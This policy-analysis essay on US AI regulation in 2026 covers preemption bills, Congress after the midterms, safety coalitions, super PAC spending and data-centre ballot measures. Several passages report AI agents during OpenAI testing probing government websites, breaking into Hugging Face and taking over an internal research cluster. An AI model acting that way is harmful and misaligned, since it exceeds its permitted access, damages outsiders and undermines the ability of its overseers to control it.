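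| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Unlike the outside testing promised in 2023, the new controls should also catch a model that misbehaves inside the company. But each company hires its own auditor, and missing a deadline breaks no law.

Meanwhile, the administration continued its campaign against state laws. In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate cases against criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. The new task force also takes over the work of the earlier AI task force and advises on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

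### The case against binding rules

Trump's main argument is the race with China. When he postponed the May order, he said the US was leading and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". The June order credits American success partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the December order on state laws, calls Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

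This argument is somewhat persuasive against rules that would stop training, but much less so against a mandatory version of the June order. A 30-day review delays a release, but the company can keep working on its next model during the review. Even if all work stopped, the review would use up one month of a lead that is about four to seven months, according to recent comparisons. The lead would shrink more if officials reviewed every new version or kept extending the deadline.

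The technology industry puts more weight on consistency. In a debate described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said, "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. He also warned that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

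CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption.

Schruers makes a reasonable case for uniform rules, but a strict national law would be just as uniform as a lenient one. His concern for small businesses hardly applies to laws that cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, since very few companies can afford such training.

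### What changed the government's position

The sequence of events suggests that new capabilities first prompted the White House to act and that incidents then widened its concerns. An article on Mondaq attributes the June order to the arrival of more capable frontier models. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate in the administration about models that could greatly speed up cyberattacks. Model control joined the federal agenda in the autumn, after OpenAI's agents had probed government websites and, in July, broken into Hugging Face.

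Other pressures built up at the same time, so the incidents were only part of the cause. An election was approaching, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Amodei and Altman had both called for the industry to pace itself. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The argument in Coxon's letter probably persuaded more people because they had just seen AI agents attack a real company. Hashim and Irwin similarly conclude that the incidents and the backlash made it politically untenable to demand preemption without a federal standard to replace state laws.

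Lintz had expected such warning shots to become "somewhat less likely" because companies might never release their most advanced models. But he also noted that open models like R1 gave more people the means to cause an incident. The Hugging Face attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, so keeping a model from the public is not enough to prevent such incidents.

AI companies may still be able to hide incidents that have no outside victim. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose the damage. Wiblin complains that OpenAI still hasn't given a full account of another incident, in which a swarm of AI agents took over one of its research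 clusters. Lintz's prediction was therefore wrong about incidents that affect outsiders, but it may be right about those that stay inside a company, which outsiders can't count.

### Federal preemption after the election

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) published a draft bill that appears to be the one known as the Great American AI Act. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the bill would have written existing federal programmes into law and allowed preemption of state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

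Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double nine times in three years, to about 500 times its current length. That pace may well not last, but even after a few doublings, a state that couldn't respond would be relying entirely on Congress to update the rules.

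Trahan changed course after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Her outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum and leave in place state laws that offer more protection. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Officials could then learn, before a model's release, how far the company had automated the research that produced it.

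But preemption was the bill's main appeal to the industry and the White House, which had called in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A floor lets California set stricter rules. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Trahan's rewrite should appeal more to the new House majority, but it gives Trump less reason to sign the bill.

### What Congress can do despite a veto

After the election, Wiblin set out what the next Congress could achieve on AI. He counted at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The Senate figure is right, but the House total has since grown. A recount in Minnesota brought it to 260 on 3 December, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, up from the earlier count in the Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Two seats in Louisiana await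 runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are likely to win both.

Wiblin's vote thresholds are also correct. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
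| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Overriding a veto would be harder in the Senate, where it would take a quarter of the Republicans, than in the House, where it would take about a sixth. Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but later said he might cooperate on healthcare, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

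Wiblin would start with measures that both parties already support. He thinks some could win 70 to 90 Senate votes, enough to override a veto. His examples include tightening chip controls and making companies protect their model weights from Chinese theft. He is less sure about whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" for AI systems.

His confidence is most justified on chip export controls. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which as introduced would let Congress block certain chip exports, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. But support for chip controls doesn't show that the same Republicans would vote to restrict American AI companies.

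Congress can also attach AI measures to bills it has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. A president who vetoes one puts military or government funding at risk. Trump did veto the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. The outgoing Congress is already trying this. As of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment to this year's defence bill would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, but the House-passed version had nothing comparable. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader both support adding chip restrictions. Lau and colleagues report that the effort gained momentum after Trump pressured Nvidia's board and the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive.

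Wiblin suggests using such bills in the next Congress to fund the federal body most likely to regulate AI. Supporters of preemption can use them too. The ten-year ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 was part of a large budget bill.

Senators can also question and reject nominees for posts that deal with AI. Democrats can do this alone with 56 seats, but Wiblin considers it the least important of his four routes.

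Congressional oversight probably offers the quickest gains, because committees can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. Wiblin wants company staff to answer under oath about the OpenAI cluster incident, the models now in training and the compute they use, and any safety tests too embarrassing to publish. He would also ask Anthropic for its evidence that further recursive self-improvement is safe. A committee with subpoena power could demand the evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment and examine trade secrets in private.

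The House may take a while to decide which committees do this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. AI companies will also have to compete for attention with investigations of Nvidia, data centres and the Trump administration itself.

### Preparing laws for the next incident

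Wiblin doesn't think these routes will be enough. He wants the government to slow the race while models are near human level, so that companies have time to test them properly, but he doesn't yet see a two-thirds majority in Congress for that. He guesses that only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override his veto. He therefore urges some advocates to draft laws now, while they have time to think.

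He expects a severe incident to change the politics greatly. Legislators who know little about AI would take over the debate, and the public might want to punish AI companies rather than spare them inconvenience. He expects better-informed groups to rally around a simple slogan, "ban superintelligence". A law written then could easily miss the actual danger, for example by banning public chatbots while still allowing automated research inside companies. This is a good reason to have a careful draft ready before an incident.

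But having a draft ready doesn't guarantee a vote. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was about ten months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, yet by December 2026 the federal government had responded mainly with a voluntary accord and new task forces. Republicans controlled both chambers during those months, so the next Congress may react differently. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response.

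## Building a public and electoral coalition

Congress is more likely to act on a well-drafted AI law if voters are asking for one. Until recently, most AI safety advocates did little to build that demand. They wrote long posts for other specialists, met officials privately and hoped that expertise would be enough. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this approach an "inside game".

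AI safety advocates avoided publicity because they worried that more attention would start a race to build the advanced AI they feared. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the danger famous in 2014, but it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Now that several companies are racing anyway, avoiding publicity achieves much less.

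In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, Lintz listed building a mass movement as a priority, but left open which policies it should demand and what idea the public could support. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests that the movement should make a pause politically plausible, even if governments eventually choose a different policy.

Sceptics worry that new coalition partners may care mostly about jobs or electricity bills, so the laws they win could fail to address loss of control of AI and human extinction. They also worry that if one party adopts the cause, the other may turn against it.

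### The vote against a ban on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, AI regulation still seemed able to unite the parties. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the amendment, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

The ban's opponents had little in common except that each stood to lose state laws. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians, whose voices Tennessee law protects from AI imitation. Seventeen Republican governors objected that the federal government was taking powers from the states. Democrats and consumer groups wanted to keep state rules on discrimination and privacy. Safety advocates were defending bills aimed at the strongest models, including New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature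 had passed a few weeks earlier.

The senators agreed less than the count suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year version with Blackburn. After she withdrew from the deal, he voted to remove the ban too. Other Republicans who might have accepted the ban had little reason to vote for it publicly when it was going to fail. The ban clearly couldn't pass in that form, but many of the 99 senators may not have wanted states to regulate AI.

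The alliance also never had to agree on what should replace the ban. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes the alliance as "almost impossibly broad", stretching from Democratic activists to people close to the right-wing site Breitbart. He thinks child-safety groups, unions and populists would never accept a deal that traded state laws for federal rules on frontier models. Safety advocates might gain from such a deal, because a strong federal law could cover the few companies they worry about most. But a parents' group would lose the state chatbot laws it had fought for and get little in return.

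### Which groups could work together

The same problem arises with nearly every possible partner. The table simplifies what each group wants, since none of them is united.

| Group | Main demand | Overlap with safety advocates | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics groups | Protection from discrimination and surveillance | Audits, disclosure and state laws | Many see talk of extinction as a distraction |
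| Left populists | Less power and wealth for technology companies | Binding rules and investigations | They distrust money from AI companies, including Anthropic |
| Right populists | Protection for families, workers and religious values | Opposition to federal preemption | They suspect a left-wing plan to control what AI can say |
| Pro-industry right | One light national standard, so that the US beats China | Federal expertise in AI | They oppose limits on development |
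| Labour unions | Secure jobs and a say in how employers use AI | Slower deployment | AI that is safe but replaces workers would still be a defeat for them |
| Parents | Chatbots that don't harm children | Legal duties for AI companies | Their laws need not cover models used only inside a company |
| Data-centre opponents | Lower bills, less pollution and local control | Fewer new data centres | A cleaner or better-located data centre might satisfy them |

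Some of the strongest critics of Trump's AI policy are his own supporters. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said the president needed to listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement. Safety advocates have tried to work with these critics through groups like Humans First, which also has a branch for people on the left.

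Trying to recruit both sides invites suspicion. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article aimed at conservatives, calls Humans First a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists created to infiltrate the right. Effective altruists, who try to do good through careful calculation, also have critics on the left. A former Biden official told Politico that left-wingers in Washington "think EAs are the devil", as quoted in Transformer. Advocacy groups make such attacks easier when they hide their donors.

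Opponents of data centres are the easiest partners to find, but their goals are often the furthest from AI safety. Black-led groups in Memphis fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility there, and Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national movement to that campaign. Angela Huffman, whose group Farm Action opposed a project in Ohio, says she isn't against AI in general.

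### What people want and how much they care

Polls show broad support for regulating AI. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In a Pew survey two months later, nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a 2026 Ipsos poll, more than 60 percent of people in each party said that the government should regulate AI and that development should slow down (Techyes, 2026).

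These answers don't show which danger people have in mind. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried about identity theft could give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

AI also ranks much lower when pollsters ask which issues matter most. Alec Tyson of Ipsos said AI and data centres weren't yet at the top of the list when people described what was on their minds. In a Marquette University poll, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

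The exit polls seem to show much greater concern. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's poll, 23 percent of voters called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called it a major factor. But a voter can name several major factors, so AI could still rank well below prices. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that in CBS's own exit poll, data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

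NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose for unrelated reasons. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which people explained their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 percent of responses, quality of life in 15 percent and utility bills in 10 percent. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or its makers.

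When most voters support AI rules but don't consider them a priority, a legislator can vote for the rules without much fear of losing votes, but can also do nothing. Advocates then gain more by making AI a higher priority for voters than by converting the remaining opponents.

### What the super PACs bought

Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It borrowed the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of supporting friendly candidates and punishing unfriendly ones in both parties. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published soon after the election, gives the main results.

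| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI regulation | Light federal rules that replace state ones |
| Major donors | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman |
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
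| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's success rate was 85 percent and Public First's was 59 percent, but the comparison means little because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. WIRED reported that Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its worst loss was in South Carolina, where AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million on Republican Senator Darline Graham. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

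The defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was the industry's most famous success, but it is weak evidence that money can defeat AI safety. Public First spent almost twice as much on his side, and his Democratic primary opponent had co-sponsored the same law, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The district was therefore going to have a representative who favoured AI regulation whoever won. Leading the Future's first attack had also helped Bores by making him better known.

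Both networks spent most of their money in primaries, where few people vote and a campaign can introduce an unknown candidate. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an Intercept analysis, which found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. November voters therefore had little chance to choose between the two sides' candidates.

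Public First can claim some important allies in the next Congress. It supported Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. But politicians don't always side with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's Republican governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

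Together the two networks spent about $117 million, roughly a quarter of what Elon Musk spent on the midterms. That is about 3 percent of the $3.5 billion that the two parties and their closest super PACs raised, according to figures in The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Spending on this scale can decide a primary, but it is too small to explain a national landslide.

### The votes on data centres

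Voters had a more direct say on data centres. Reports on the local ballot measures differ, mainly because they count different things. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, all with final results, and finds that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40.

The figure of 44 out of 45 covers the same day and the same ten states. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) attributes it to Rosebud Consulting. The Ohio Capital Journal reported the same result with two more measures still undecided, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Both lists include 21 measures in Ohio, so the longer list's four extra measures come from other states. The compilers probably disagreed about which local rules count as data-centre measures. One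 borderline case, in Kansas, banned a type of battery storage.

A third figure, 46 out of 47, covers all of 2026 up to 4 November. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that the site Ballotpedia had found at least 50 measures for the year, three of them still undecided. The best figure for election day is therefore 40 out of 41. The single exception in every count is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected extra reviews of large industrial projects.

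Many of the measures were much less strict than a total ban. The most common type limited how much power a facility could draw, usually to 25 megawatts, and a measure in Maine paused construction for 180 days. Other places went further, such as Piqua, Ohio, where voters banned data centres and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta.

These votes will do little to slow frontier AI for now. Ohio projects that already have permits will mostly go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), and companies can build elsewhere. Local limits may even help the largest companies, because data centres that already have approval and power become more valuable when newcomers can't build. A statewide ban would be harder to avoid. The group Conserve Ohio wants the 2027 ballot to include a statewide ban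 on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts.

### Why the election can't isolate the effect of AI

Democrats won both chambers, and their House majority is their largest since 1990, according to The Korea Times. Several winners had campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown called his opponent in Ohio's Senate race "the face of data centers". Gina Hinojosa promised to stop construction of new data centres in Texas and unseated Governor Greg Abbott.

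But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about prices and the war with Iran. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) names the cost of living and perceived corruption as the issues that defined the campaign. People blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, so votes cast over the cost of living could look like votes about AI.

The Conversation's survey tried to separate the two. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, so it is less likely to exist simply because Democrats disliked data centres more. But people who were already angry with Trump may have turned against data centres because he promoted them, and a single survey can't show which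 opinion came first.

The issue could still have decided close races. Brown won by 50 to 45.1 percent, so he would have lost if about 2.5 percent of voters had switched from him to his opponent. An issue that ranks tenth in a poll can matter if it changes that many votes. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing similar counties with and without a proposed data centre, before and after the proposal became public.

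Lintz gave the Democrats a 70 percent chance of winning the House and a 20 percent chance of winning the Senate, and they won both. A single election can't show that his forecasts were wrong, but this one does show the risk of planning around the more likely outcome. Lintz listed appeals to the American left among the strategies that now looked less likely to work soon, but he also warned against alienating the left and suggested in a footnote that part of the community keep working with it. People who acted on his assessment but ignored these caveats now have few allies in the party that will run Congress.

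### The case for a broader base

The midterms give some support to Transformer's argument that safety advocates should start from what already worries people. A March protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, with slogans that few outsiders would understand. In November, a measure to restrict data centres won nearly 80 percent of the vote in Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and trucks. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that people who care about immediate problems can still believe in the more distant danger.

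Whether safety advocates should accept a diluted law depends on how much a broad coalition raises the chance of passing one. Suppose a narrow campaign has a 5 percent chance of passing a law that achieves 80 percent of what advocates want, while a broad coalition has a 30 percent chance of passing one that achieves 20 percent. The expected value is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for the narrow campaign and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the coalition. Under these assumptions, the coalition is the better choice as long as its law achieves more than about 13 percent of what advocates want.

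A limit on data centres in one town or a law that covers only chatbots for children would fall well below that level, but a broad AI bill that includes reporting on internal models could easily exceed it. Advocates therefore need people involved when the coalition drafts its laws, and Wiener's election matters more for that than the size of a protest. There is also some sign that a popular campaign can still address the larger danger. Georgia's Senator Jon Ossoff spoke of the risk of human extinction in his victory speech.

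Transformer also cites the risk of violence as a reason to broaden the movement. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had written online about extinction risk and posted in the Discord group of PauseAI, a campaign organisation. PauseAI condemned the attack, but many people on social media cheered it. Transformer suggests that such violence was foreseeable, given that experts had raised the alarm without building a movement that could turn fear into political action. That is plausible, but one attack isn't enough to establish it, and large movements have violent followers too.

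### Running against the AI companies

Left populists want an opponent as well as a broad coalition, and they have chosen technology billionaires. After the election, Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, said Democrats must make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*). This message connects AI to wages, bills and political corruption, which are already among voters' main concerns. It also gives voters a reason to care about AI companies even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

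It did very well in November, but so did most Democratic messages. The greater difficulty comes after the election, because Trump can still veto any law. A reader who replied to Transformer argued that a purely left-wing movement won't persuade a right-wing administration, and that the populist right has its own reasons to fear mass unemployment and extinction.

The populists' demands may also not affect the AI race. In October, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the investment boom collapses. Congress could adopt that resolution and make the companies pay for their own electricity without learning anything about what the companies' unreleased models can do.

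The source of the safety movement's money is another obstacle to a coalition. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, defeat the progressive Nida Allam in a close primary. For the safety side, this protected a useful legislator, but for Allam's side it meant that a group with money from an AI company had helped to beat a left-wing candidate. Campaigners against AI billionaires will find it hard to treat such a group as an ally.

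### Whether partisan support does much harm

The LessWrong post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that advocates worry too much about losing the other party. If a cause is already popular, a politician who adopts it gains support and the cause loses little. The post points out that Trump backed down on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. It also recommends funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk, so it isn't arguing that AI safety should become a Democratic movement.

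The dispute over data centres suggests that a popular cause can keep its support among Republicans after Democrats take it up. Democrats campaigned against data centres for about a year while Trump promoted them, yet 52 percent of Republicans in The Conversation's August survey still opposed one in their community, as did most Republicans in CBS's exit poll. Abbott, who had wanted Texas to be the centre of AI development, even moved towards the Democrats' position by saying he would stop issuing permits, but he still lost.

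Democrats still oppose local data centres more than Republicans do, by 76 percent to 52 percent in the August survey. Without an earlier survey that asked the same question, nobody can say whether the campaign widened that gap.

A harder problem for garrison is that voters and legislators can respond differently. For years, most Republican voters have supported background checks for all gun buyers, but most Republicans in Congress still vote against them. People can also see a data centre and read their electricity bill, but they would have to trust somebody's account of an unreleased model. If they trust only their own party's experts, partisan fights could damage AI safety more than they damaged limits on data centres. *The current AI strategic landscape* pessimistically compares AI with climate change, where experts and campaigners have fought companies and governments for decades, and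 concludes that AI may not leave enough time for a struggle like that.

The argument is therefore strongest for simple demands that already have support in both parties, such as mandatory testing. Advocates can keep Republican support for these demands only by giving Republicans some of the credit.

### The arrival of new money

Leicht warns about the movement's own donors. Many employees of AI companies care deeply about safety and are about to become very rich as their employers sell shares to the public, which Anthropic did in November. He thinks their money could improve American AI policy, but only a handful of safety organisations in Washington are ready to spend it. If most of it goes to them, he argues, opponents will have an obvious target, and politicians with other ideas about safety will have no one to work with.

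Leicht's main example is Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill, which combined stronger safety rules with preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group with links to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. The ads tied preemption to murders and school shootings and left out what the bill would do for AI safety. Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, fears that the next legislator who considers a compromise will expect similar attacks.

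The group was counting on a better deal later, and Trahan's post-election rewrite, which spares stronger state laws, suggests that it was right. But it was right partly because Democrats won the Senate, which Lintz had considered unlikely. Republicans also haven't agreed to the new version yet, so the group may have rejected a bill that could pass in favor of one that can't. Leicht himself, though, thought the original would almost certainly have failed.

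The other side's experience supports his point about backlash. Leading the Future announced its huge budget to frighten legislators, and Bores used the attack to present himself as the candidate the industry feared. After the group helped defeat him, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Safety donors have so far avoided a backlash on that scale, though Public First has already outspent Leading the Future.

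Spreading the money among more organisations, as Leicht recommends, would make room for conservatives, people willing to trade away some state laws, and donors who dislike the current groups. But it would also let a hostile White House play the groups off against each other by making a deal with whichever asked for least. More groups won't reduce suspicion if they all depend on the same few hundred shareholders. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that half of the $80 million raised by Public First's parent organisation came from Anthropic. Small donations from people with no stake in an AI company would help the movement's reputation more than their dollar value suggests.
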